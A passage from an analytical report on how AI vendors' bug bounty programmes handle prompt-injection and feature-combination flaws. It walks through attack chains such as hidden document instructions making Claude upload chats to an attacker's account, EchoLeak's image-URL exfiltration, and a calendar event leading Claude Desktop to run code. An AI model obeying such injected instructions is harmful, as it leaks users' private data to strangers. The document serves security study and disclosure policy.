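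However, her choice of words may not bind the company. A vendor that accepts data access flaws may be thinking of a server that shows one customer another customer's files. In the calendar case, the assistant had permission to read the chats and send email. A strict reviewer could therefore conclude that nothing broke an access rule, even though a stranger ended up with the user's private conversations.

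The percentages also describe written policies, not decisions on actual reports. Some are based on very few cases, and vendors chose which flaws to mention. The policy data end in August 2025, before Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws and before OpenAI began paying for reports of many kinds of agent failure.

### How four companies treat the model's part

Google's rules have come to give more weight to an attack's consequences. In October 2023, Google set out criteria for AI reports (Google, 2023), and by early 2025 these were part of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. The rules covered prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts or assets. The calendar leak did not fit this description well, because it copies private information but leaves the account mostly unchanged.

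Google opened a separate AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025, as Kotsovinos and Flynn announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (2025). According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google staff conceded that before then "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". The new programme accepts reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, and of attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. For Google's flagship products, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists maximum rewards of $20,000 for the first kind and $15,000 for the second.

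In its report on the launch of Google's program, SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. But Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's qualifying examples as a prompt injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Both accounts can be right if Google excludes an injection that changes only the model's answer and accepts one that also moves private data. The accepted example closely resembles the calendar leak. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports a comparable case at Google, in which a hostile calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off lights.

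OpenAI changed its position more sharply. In the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, the company argued that model security problems did not suit a bug bounty because they were not separate flaws that it could fix directly. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers attacks in which text reliably takes control of a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It still excludes jailbreaks but explicitly includes risks involving MCP, though researchers must obey the terms of any third party whose service they test.

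OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports between their two programmes according to "scope and ownership", so the finder of the calendar leak no longer has to decide whether the model or the software was to blame before choosing a form. However, the arrangement works only inside OpenAI and does not send reports to the developer of an outside connector.

Anthropic sets a firmer boundary in its May 2026 programme, which covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company gives a separate email address for these. The exclusion does not mention prompt injection, so a reviewer could classify the calendar leak as a bad response by the model or as a failure of the product to contain private data. A report about Claude's Files API raised the same question of classification.

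Microsoft similarly does not pay for reports of content-related problems, but accepts them through the same portal under the heading "AI derived harm". Eligibility also depends on the product. Microsoft says its consumer Copilot bounty covers assistants that researchers test with a personal account. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) extended that bounty to moderate-severity flaws, with rewards of up to $5,000.

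Between 17 February and 18 March 2026, Microsoft offered $250 to $30,000 for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, but only to participants in a live hacking event. Outside that event, someone who found the calendar leak in a workplace product might have to rely on the standard awards, which are $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw, $2,500 for an important one and nothing for a moderate one. The same leak could therefore earn a reward in the consumer product but not in the product a small firm would buy.

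### Chains and user settings

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, unless a researcher needs to chain several to demonstrate their impact. The exception helps with a familiar kind of attack, in which one minor bug gives access to another. The researcher can show the final harm in one report, rather than file each bug separately and have staff dismiss each as trivial.

The calendar leak chains together features that are not vulnerabilities by themselves, so the rule about chaining vulnerabilities, read literally, does not cover it. A sympathetic reviewer could still accept the whole leak as one vulnerability, caused by the product's failure to control how data moves between features. The rule does not prevent this, but it also does not require the reviewer to assess the features together.

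Anthropic explicitly holds users responsible for one compositional risk when they turn on Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode. In this mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability in Claude Code.

This rule has some justification, because the user chose the mode and Anthropic cannot know what every other program on her computer will do with a changed file. But she agreed only to automatic edits, which is a smaller permission than letting the agent run programs. Developers also keep files in a project so that other software can use them. Anthropic foresaw the combination well enough to write a rule about it, so it may be better able than many users to recognise the danger.

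Google's coding tool, Antigravity, has had a similar problem. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) describes how Antigravity's agent could edit project settings without asking, and other parts of the editor could then run a program. ndevtk adds that the agent in Visual Studio Code, a rival editor, has a protection against this attack. This protection weakens the argument that only the user can prevent such combinations.

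Google treats the user's setting as a boundary it must enforce. In guidance on Antigravity quoted by ndevtk, Google asks people to file a report if the policy for automatically running commands is off. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found a flaw that let an attacker run programs even in Secure Mode, a setting for cautious users. Google received the report on 6 January 2026, patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty.

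Anthropic's clause and Google's guidance are alike in that both assign responsibility according to what the user allowed or restricted. Anthropic declines responsibility for dangers that follow from a permission the user granted, while Google accepts it for dangers that get past a restriction the user imposed. This leaves the calendar user in a weak position, because nobody offered her a setting to prevent her old chats from being sent to a stranger, so the attacker had no such restriction to break.

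### Known problems and written warnings

A company can accept responsibility for a flaw and still exclude it from its bug bounty. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, reports that Google kept a public list of known issues for Antigravity. The list included data exfiltration and running programs through prompt injection of the browser agent. Google was working on fixes but paid no bounty for new reports of these problems.

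The combination Google listed resembles the calendar leak. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which a web page gave Antigravity's agent hostile instructions, and the agent then read passwords and code from the user's files and sent them out through its browser. Another researcher reported that Antigravity could also leak data when it displayed an image, and said Google had marked the report as intended behaviour.

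Google acknowledges that it has work to do when it calls a problem a known issue, but not when it calls the problem intended behaviour. The researcher isn't paid in either case, so payment records alone would not show which flaws Google had agreed to fix.

A public list of known issues saves researchers from spending weeks on a problem the company already understands, but it may also discourage them from looking for new versions of that problem. This matters for risks that arise from combining features, because a broad entry such as "data exfiltration through prompt injection" can cover many combinations that need different fixes.

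Other companies handle known problems less clearly. In May 2026, Anthropic warned researchers that it was preparing a broad fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and would probably close reports of them as duplicates. Microsoft's rules are contradictory. Its eligibility criteria exclude flaws the company already knew about, but according to its FAQ, the first outside report of a known flaw can still earn a reward if Microsoft has not released a fix.

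Bounty rules may also exclude flaws that a company addresses only with a written warning. For example, a company might respond to the calendar leak by advising customers not to combine memory with email. Microsoft excludes flaws that it addresses through documentation without changing the product or its code, while Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk.

These rules make the reward depend on how the company chooses to respond. Suppose a researcher shows that the assistant can leak private chats. The report may qualify as a serious vulnerability if the company adds an approval step for unfamiliar addresses, but it earns $100 or nothing if the company adds a warning to the manual. The harm to the user is the same in both cases, and the warning leaves the dangerous combination in place. By paying a small award, Anthropic at least recognises that the researcher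 found something customers needed to know.

### Flaws that involve another company

Connectors from outside suppliers make reporting harder. Microsoft's bounty rules cover third-party components that it supplies by default with its own products. For third-party software more generally, a flaw must have a qualifying effect on a Microsoft service. Microsoft excludes the flaw if the researcher has already reported it to the affected vendor or if that vendor's own bounty programme covers it.

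This avoids paying twice for one bug, but it works badly when two companies each need to change something. A researcher who tells the connector's author first may lose the Microsoft reward. If she tells Microsoft first, she must keep the details confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Microsoft may share parts of the report with the other company, but only after notifying her and getting that company's promise not to take legal action.

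Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw to third parties until it gives written confirmation, but they may report similar flaws in other organisations' services. If Anthropic coordinates a third party's repair, it may pay $100. A researcher who finds a dangerous interaction between Claude and an outside connector could therefore earn less because the connector's author is the best person to fix it.

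Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they use and where researchers should report flaws. Either step would help a researcher find the next recipient, but would not require that recipient to accept a problem that arises only in someone else's product.

### The reasons for exclusion

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors exclude AI flaws. Eight vendors cited too little demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said they could not reliably reproduce it, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch the flaw. Some of these reasons are stronger than others when a vendor applies them to a combination of features.

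Expected behaviour is a poor reason to dismiss the calendar leak. Each feature involved behaves as expected, so a company that accepts this reason would also dismiss every other risk that arises only when features are combined. Google takes a better approach in its rules for abuse reports. It describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", but concludes that the features need protection. One of its examples is a tool that finds a user's friends from her contacts. The tool is useful, but without a limit on searches, a spammer could use it to build a large database of people.

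Google's *What is an abuse risk?* excludes isolated incidents and covers only attacks that can scale up or affect privacy. The calendar leak would qualify because it exposes private chats, but a combination of features that let a stranger delete one user's files might not.

The lack of a clear fix is a stronger reason to exclude a report when the only remedy is retraining the model, because engineers cannot be sure that retraining will remove one bad response without changing others. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty still reflects this concern. For harms outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay when researchers identify a direct route to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The calendar leak meets that test, since the product team could block email to unfamiliar addresses. But a researcher outside the company may not know enough about the product to propose the right change.

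Poor reproducibility is a practical problem because a model may respond differently to the same text. OpenAI requires prompt injection attacks in its main agent category to work at least 50% of the time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Staff need five attempts for a better than 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in 50% of attempts, and 59 for one that appears in 5%. They would also have to make many attempts after a repair to find out whether it worked.

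By the same formula, an unreliable attack can still be dangerous. If an attack works 10% of the time and a stranger sends 20 invitations, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. The stranger can send the invitations to 20 different people.

A fixed threshold may also exclude long chains more often than short ones. If each step of a three-step attack succeeds independently 75% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 42% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that success fell as chains of skills grew longer, which fits this pattern. OpenAI's threshold is a reasonable way to ration staff time, but it is therefore a poor measure of the danger to users.

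### The calendar assistant under each programme

The table assumes that each company built the whole assistant and that a researcher has demonstrated the leak safely on her own accounts.

| Programme | Ground for acceptance | Ground for exclusion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The product's code failed to contain private data | The model gave a bad response | Uncertain |
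| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hostile text made an agent leak a user's data | The attack works less than half the time | Accepted if reliable |
| Google, October 2025 | The attack sent private data out without approval, which SecurityWeek lists as in scope | Google already lists the problem as a known issue | Accepted if new |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | The attack disclosed information | Staff class it as a content problem or rate it too low | Depends on severity and product |

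OpenAI and Google offer the clearest route for reporting this kind of harm because they name it in their rules. Anthropic might well accept the report too, but the researcher cannot tell from its published exclusion how the company would classify a prompt injection that causes a leak.

The results are less certain if an outside developer built the calendar connector. OpenAI's rules include MCP risks, so the leak could still be in scope, though the developer's terms might restrict testing. Microsoft would want proof that the leak affects its own service. Anthropic might pay only $100 if the connector's developer fixed the leak.

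A company might also hold the user responsible if she had allowed the assistant to send email without asking, comparing her choice to turning on auto-accept-edits mode. Anthropic's clause covers only Claude Code, so it would not settle the case. The comparison is also imperfect, because she gave the assistant permission to send messages on her behalf and the stranger used it to send his own.

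## Reports that vendors class as model behaviour

In October 2025, Anthropic had to classify a real leak that closely resembled the one in the calendar assistant. A stranger's text led Claude to collect a user's past conversation and send it out, using only features that Anthropic intended to offer. The company first treated the report as a model safety issue, then reversed that decision five days later.

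### The Files API case

Johann Rehberger found the leak after Anthropic allowed Claude's code execution tool to make network requests. Claude ran its programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default could reach only a short list of approved addresses. Rehberger explains in *Claude Pirate*, an article on his blog Embrace The Red, that the list was meant for downloading software packages but also included the address of Anthropic's services for developers.

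One of those services, the Files API, stores files in a customer's Anthropic account. Each upload includes a secret code, called an API key, that identifies the account. Rehberger put hidden instructions and his own key in a document. When Claude followed the instructions, the file went to his account instead of the user's.

| Feature | Intended use | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Document reading | Summarise a file for the user | A way to give Claude instructions |
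| Chat memory | Refer back to earlier conversations | Private data |
| Code execution | Analyse data and create files | A means of saving the data and starting an upload |
| Approved addresses | Let Claude's programs download software | A route out of the sandbox |
| Files API | Store files in a customer's account | A place to collect the data |

In the demonstration, the user asked Claude only to summarise the document. Claude saved her latest conversation to a file and uploaded it, and Rehberger could then open it from his own account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and an attacker could make several.

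Chat memory was the easiest of these features to replace with another source of data. Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending out project files or data from connected Google services. Switching off memory would therefore have protected the old chats, but an attacker could still have used the same method to extract anything else Claude could read.

Claude offered some protection. Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused further attempts for some time, partly because it treated a key in a document as suspicious. He eventually produced a version that worked. An attacker can make the same revisions in private and send the victim only the final document.

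Rehberger reported the leak through the bug bounty platform HackerOne on 25 October 2025. An hour later, the report was closed as "explicitly out of scope" on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed. He distinguished safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries, and argued that the default network setting was a security vulnerability.

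His distinction is a little too simple, since AI companies also use "safety" for deliberate misuse, such as jailbreaks. But in a typical jailbreak the user tries to make the model misbehave, whereas here the user was the victim of an outsider who obtained her data.

On 30 October, Anthropic told Rehberger that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed his report, and it blamed the closure on a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that this happened after he had published his findings. The mistake was easy to make because every leak of this kind begins with a model doing something it shouldn't. A researcher who accepted the first answer might never have learned that it was wrong.

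Rehberger proposed restricting the sandbox to communicating only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic would not have to retrain Claude, and a stranger could still mislead it, but no upload could reach the stranger's account. The fix would close only this route, and Rehberger warned that other approved addresses might offer similar ones. Anthropic's documentation instead advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

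### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work with files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the Files API route also worked in Cowork.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file disguised as a skill that contained hidden instructions. When she asked Cowork to analyse her documents, it uploaded one containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The private data came from a local folder instead of chat memory, but it left in the same way.

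PromptArmor used Claude Haiku in this demonstration. In another test, Opus 4.5, which is known for resisting injection better, sent out customer records by the same route. A stronger model might have made the attack harder, but the product still needed to change.

PromptArmor described the October flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". Its demonstration supports this at least for Cowork, whose sandbox still allowed uploads to any Anthropic account eleven weeks after Anthropic accepted such reports as in scope.

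Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned users about prompt injection when it launched Cowork, and left them much of the responsibility for avoiding it. Anthropic's support page advised users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that users without technical training could not be expected to recognise an attack. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk after the disclosure and said it was updating the virtual machine, the isolated software computer in which Cowork runs code.

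Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 May, gives a fuller explanation. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic's engineers write. They had thought of the approved list as a set of safe destinations, but they now see each entry as granting every capability available at that address. In this case, that included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

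Anthropic's fix was close to what Rehberger suggested. A filter inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's services and passes only requests that carry the session's own credentials, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic credits an outside disclosure about Cowork but does not mention the October report. It gives no date for the fix and does not say whether it made a similar change to the chat product that Rehberger tested.

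Anthropic put the filter in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by other customers' software. The staff who run the Files API could not have recognised the theft from the upload alone. Anthropic owned every feature in the chain, but the information needed to stop the leak was available only in the product that combined them.

The engineers also classify prompt injection as an outside attack, separate from model misbehaviour. They write that the model's defences "couldn't help" in this case because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. That goes too far, because Claude had refused some of Rehberger's attempts. Even so, the claim is hard to reconcile with the October decision to treat the same route as a model safety issue.

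### Hidden text in Gemini

Google gave a different reason for declining a report about its Gemini assistant. According to the security site BeyondMachines, the security firm FireTail told Google on 18 September 2025 that Gemini was open to "ASCII smuggling", in which an attacker hides text in characters that software reads but screens do not display.

In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the researcher vict0ni describes a calendar invitation that appeared under the title "Meeting". Gemini gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also change the organiser's name and the meeting link in Gemini's account of the event. The user did not have to accept the invitation first.

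Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. This means the attacker still has to deceive a person. It fairly describes the calendar demonstration, in which Gemini gave false information but no private data left the account. FireTail's researchers also warned that hidden commands in an email could make an assistant search an inbox and send out what it found. That attack would be more serious, but the assistant would also need a way to send data.

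Still, the label is misleading about who could prevent the deception. People can learn to check an invitation for signs of fraud. Here, though, the harm came from text that Gemini read but the calendar did not display, so even a careful user would have seen nothing suspicious in the calendar.

A product team can remove the invisible characters before text reaches the model. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack by cleaning their input in some such way, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. Google could reasonably say that filtering would not end this kind of fraud, because a stranger could still write a visible lie in an invitation, but the user would at least see the same text as her assistant.

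Microsoft had already treated hidden characters as a security problem when an attack used them to steal data. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot that combined hidden characters with prompt injection. Rehberger helped to identify the attack, and Microsoft patched the vulnerability without disclosing how. The technique overlapped with FireTail's, but the attacker obtained private information instead of only misleading the user.

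### Microsoft's security boundary

Microsoft rejected several Copilot findings in early 2026. The IT firm TecnetOne reports that John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, found ways to reveal Copilot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), upload a file type it normally refuses, and run commands in its isolated computing environment. Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the security site HackingPassion.

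According to TecnetOne, Microsoft applied its published criteria and found that the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Russell countered that Claude had refused the same inputs, so Copilot's behaviour could not be an unavoidable limitation of language models.

Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have done something, but it doesn't address Microsoft's main point that his findings harmed no one. A user who runs a command in an environment set aside for her own session has not attacked another customer. TecnetOne also cites guidance from OWASP, a security project, that exposing a system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself but becomes a problem if the prompt contains secrets or the product relies on it to enforce security rules.

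Microsoft's test works less well for compositional risks if staff apply it to one behaviour at a time. In the Files API case, Claude's code execution tool also ran commands in an isolated environment, and the danger came from adding a route to someone else's account. Russell did not show that Copilot had such a route, so Microsoft's decision may have been right for the product as it stood. The finding would be worth reassessing if Microsoft later gave that environment network access or more private data.

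Microsoft did act when data reached an outsider. In the same month, it patched Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that used one link to take over a session and extract data, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, resembles the Files API case even more closely. A stranger sent an email containing instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with private material and put some of that material in the address of an image. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without the user clicking on anything. The browser would contact only approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

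Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers and gave the whole attack chain one identifier, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. Like the Files API attack, EchoLeak began with a stranger's text, used the assistant's access to private data, and sent that data out through a service the vendor trusted because it was the vendor's own. Microsoft recorded a critical vulnerability, whereas Anthropic first answered that the problem lay outside its security programme.

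EchoLeak may have been easier to accept because the attack got past Microsoft's filters for catching hostile instructions and removing outside links, so engineers could identify protections that had failed. In the Files API case, the sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic, as intended.

Microsoft has since treated another chain, SearchLeak, in the same way, assigning the whole chain CVE-2026-42824 and rating it critical. A single click could expose a victim's email, calendar and stored files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports that the security firm Varonis found the attack linked three weaknesses, none of which was especially worrying alone. A vendor can evidently assign a CVE to a chain if it is willing to assess the combined effect instead of each weakness separately.

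### ChatGPhish and the labels that explain little

*ChatGPhish*, by the security firm Permiso, describes what happened when a Firefox user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contained a stranger's instructions. ChatGPT summarised the page, then added a false warning about the user's account. OpenAI did not describe this as model behaviour, but its responses left Permiso similarly unsure whether anyone would act.

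ChatGPT's interface made the stranger's link clickable and automatically loaded images from outside addresses. An image could be a QR code that sent the user's phone to a fraudulent site. Loading the image also gave the attacker the user's IP address, some browser details and the time of the answer. Permiso did not show that any chats leaked, so the direct loss of data was much smaller than in EchoLeak.

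The summary feature brought in the stranger's text, and the interface showed it as part of ChatGPT's answer. Permiso therefore blames the way ChatGPT displays content and says Firefox is not at fault for passing the page along. OpenAI could show which links came from the page, or stop loading the page's images, without making the model better at recognising hostile text.

Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026. The next day, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which OpenAI first classed as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published its findings on 29 May. Shortly afterwards, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* found no sign of a fix.

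OpenAI's first answer may have been fair, and its last could mean that staff were already working on the problem. But "not applicable" means that no fix is needed, while "duplicate" means that OpenAI's decision about the original report also covers this one. Permiso could not tell from the label what that decision was.

### Whether a misled model leaves a bug to fix

The vendors' best argument is that engineers cannot fix a model's judgement the way they fix a faulty line of code. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection "challenging to mitigate", and Anthropic's test results support this. On one benchmark of such attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but this rose to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Anthropic concludes that protection in the model will never be completely effective. A report that shows only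 that a model followed a stranger's instructions therefore describes a weakness the vendor already knows about and cannot fully remove.

Researchers can ask for something more modest than a model that nobody can fool. Rehberger asked Anthropic to stop data from reaching another customer's account, and the company eventually did so with ordinary software. The vendor could still report the model's mistake to the people who train it while the product team blocked the transfer.

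Anthropic provides further evidence for this approach from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending out secret credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the instructions himself, little marked them as suspect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

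Product controls depend on software recognising the harmful outcome. A sandbox can check whether an upload is going to the user's account, but a similar rule is much harder to write for the self-copying Word instructions that Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, writes that the instructions also made Copilot alter the figures in a report.

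The user had asked Copilot to write the document, so a simple rule cannot block every edit, and software may be unable to detect that a particular figure is wrong. Microsoft could still try to keep hidden text out of the model's input or the finished file. The argument that there is no discrete bug is more persuasive here than in the Files API case, where the data visibly went to the wrong account. Gemini's calendar problem falls between the two, because Google could remove invisible characters but could not verify everything in an invitation.

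Even a good product control needs maintenance, because a new function at an approved address can create a leak in a product that nobody has changed. Anthropic now treats every function at such an address as a possible way out of the sandbox. Whoever maintains the sandbox has to know what other teams add to the services it can reach.

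## Risks that vendors assign to the user's settings and consent

Anthropic supplied every feature in the Files API leak, so nobody else could have fixed it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the user installed part of the chain or clicked a button that allowed it. In 2026 Anthropic declined several reports because, in its view, the user had agreed to the behaviour, but it accepted others that looked much the same.

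### A calendar event that ran a program

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers. Users can add desktop extensions, which are connectors that install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. These extensions run outside any sandbox, so they can do whatever the user's account can do, including reading files and starting programs.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which the browser security firm published in February 2026, describes an attack with four steps:

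1. The user connects Google Calendar to Claude and separately installs Desktop Commander, a tool that can run programs on her computer.
2. An outsider adds an event called "Task Management" to her calendar, with instructions to download some code and run it.
3. The user asks Claude to check her latest events and "take care of it" for her.
4. Claude treats the event's text as the task and passes it to Desktop Commander, which runs the code.

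The event contained no hidden text or clever wording. Claude passed the stranger's instructions from the calendar connector, which could not run anything, to Desktop Commander, which could run programs but did not read the calendar. It did this after a request that a human assistant would probably have taken to mean sorting out some meetings.

LayerX said the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and scored it 10.0. It did not say how many of those users had installed both a source of outside text and a tool that runs programs, so the number exposed may have been much smaller.

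Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described Claude Desktop's connectors as a local development tool and said that users choose which ones to run and what to permit. A spokesperson told Security Boulevard that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing protections.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, LayerX's researchers gave a different account of Anthropic's reasons, saying it had declined because the behaviour matched its intended design, which favours autonomy and cooperation between extensions. If that account is accurate, it weakens the argument from user configuration, because Anthropic chose to let Claude combine the tools freely, even if the user chose the tools.

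### What the user had already allowed

LayerX wrote that the attack needed "no confirmation prompt". Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim must have given the tools permission to run "without prompts". Both statements can be true, because a user who had earlier told Claude Desktop to stop asking about a tool would see no prompt during the attack.

LayerX does not describe the permissions on its test computer, so its report doesn't rule this out. But even if Anthropic is right, a user who lets Claude run programs uninterrupted for her coding work has not agreed to let it do so when the instructions come from an invitation.

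Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who led the work, argued that Anthropic could have asked again at that point. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), he said that agents he had tested from Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. The comparison is imperfect because most rival agents, as Paz's colleague Eyal Arazi pointed out, work inside a browser, which isolates them from the rest of the computer and so gives them less power.

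LayerX reported no fix when it published. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since changed how Claude Desktop combines extensions.

### How consent changes the severity score

Paz scored the flaw himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. Three of the eight inputs to the version 3.0 score measure damage. The argument about consent does not affect those three, because a program running under a user's account can read, change or delete that user's files regardless of who gave permission.

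The argument does affect two other metrics. "User interaction" records whether anyone besides the attacker must do something for the attack to work, and "attack complexity" records whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. A scorer can give a 10.0 only by deciding that no user interaction is needed, which is hard to defend here because Claude acted only after the user asked it to deal with her calendar.

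If she also had to approve the program at the time, user interaction would be even clearer. An approval from weeks earlier is more like a setting. Under version 3.0, scorers can count settings towards complexity. Under version 3.1, they are supposed to assume that the product is already in the vulnerable configuration, so Anthropic's point about configuration would not lower the basic score.

The scores below follow from the version 3.0 formula. They all assume a network attack that does the maximum damage and reaches beyond the flawed software.

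| What the scorer assumes | Score |
|---|---:|
| The user does nothing, and the attack is simple | 10.0 |
| The user must make a request | 9.6 |
| The user must make a request, and the attack depends on her settings | 8.3 |
| As above, and the attacker needs some privileges | 8.0 |
| As above, but the attacker needs high privileges | 7.6 |

Geordie AI, which sells controls for AI agents, proposed a score between 7.6 and 8.0 in *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, citing the settings the attack requires and the user's request. It did not publish its inputs, but the last two rows of the table produce the same range. If Geordie AI used those values, its score is too low, because the attacker needs no privileges on the computer. Claude uses the user's privileges on the attacker's behalf.

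Every score in the table still counts as high or critical. The user's consent may explain why Anthropic declined the report, but it doesn't make the flaw minor.

### A trust question that stopped mentioning connectors

In the Claude Desktop case, the user had at least installed the dangerous tool, but a dispute about Claude Code three months later concerned a tool that came from the attacker.

Developers often download project folders written by strangers and open them in a coding agent. A folder can include a file that lists the connectors Claude Code should start, and a settings file that approves those connectors in advance. Teams use these files so that everyone on a project has the same tools.

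Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security firm Adversa AI, showed how a stranger could use a hostile folder to run a program on a developer's computer. When the developer opened the folder, Claude Code asked whether she trusted it. If she pressed Enter, the stranger's connector started as an ordinary program with all her privileges, before she had asked Claude to do anything. It could read her passwords and other projects. The model took no part in the attack, so nobody could class it as a model failure.

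Anthropic declined this report too. It argued that the trust question is the security boundary for everything in the project, and that a user who answers yes has consented to all of the project's settings. Utevsky accepted that Anthropic may draw its boundary there, but objected to the information the user got from the question.

An earlier version of the question included a warning that connectors in the project could run code, and an option to trust the folder but leave the connectors off. From version 2.1 of Claude Code, the question was only whether this was "a project you created or one you trust", with a note that Claude would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A developer could reasonably take "here" to mean the project folder, but the connector could reach the whole computer.

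Adversa AI also tested three rival command-line coding tools. All three started a project's connectors once the user trusted the folder and offered trust as the default answer, but they gave the user different amounts of information.

| Tool | Question mentions connectors | Question lists each connector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
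| Google's Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

This comparison partly supports Anthropic, because it shows that the company was following a common practice. But it also shows that a vendor can name the connectors and still offer the feature.

Anthropic asked for consent more carefully when a project tried to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts. The developer then saw a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default answer. Utevsky argued that starting a stranger's connector was more dangerous, because it didn't depend on Claude choosing to act. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the extra warning added a layer of defence. That may explain the difference to an engineer, but a developer reading the screens would probably conclude that the option without a red warning was safer.

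Organisations can avoid the problem by locking the relevant settings centrally, so that a project's files cannot override them. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his firm had rarely seen customers do this. A developer working alone can lock the settings on her own machine, but she would first have to know about the danger.

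### How long one answer lasts

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes an open-source maintainer with an even better reason to answer yes, since she wrote what is in the folder. Months later, she switches to a stranger's proposed version of the project to review it and opens Claude Code. Claude Code does not ask again whether she trusts the folder, because it has already recorded her answer, and it starts a connector the stranger has added.

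Anthropic said this was "working as designed". Once a user trusts a folder, that trust covers anything they later bring into it, including other people's versions. Anthropic noted that Microsoft's code editor VS Code uses the same rule.

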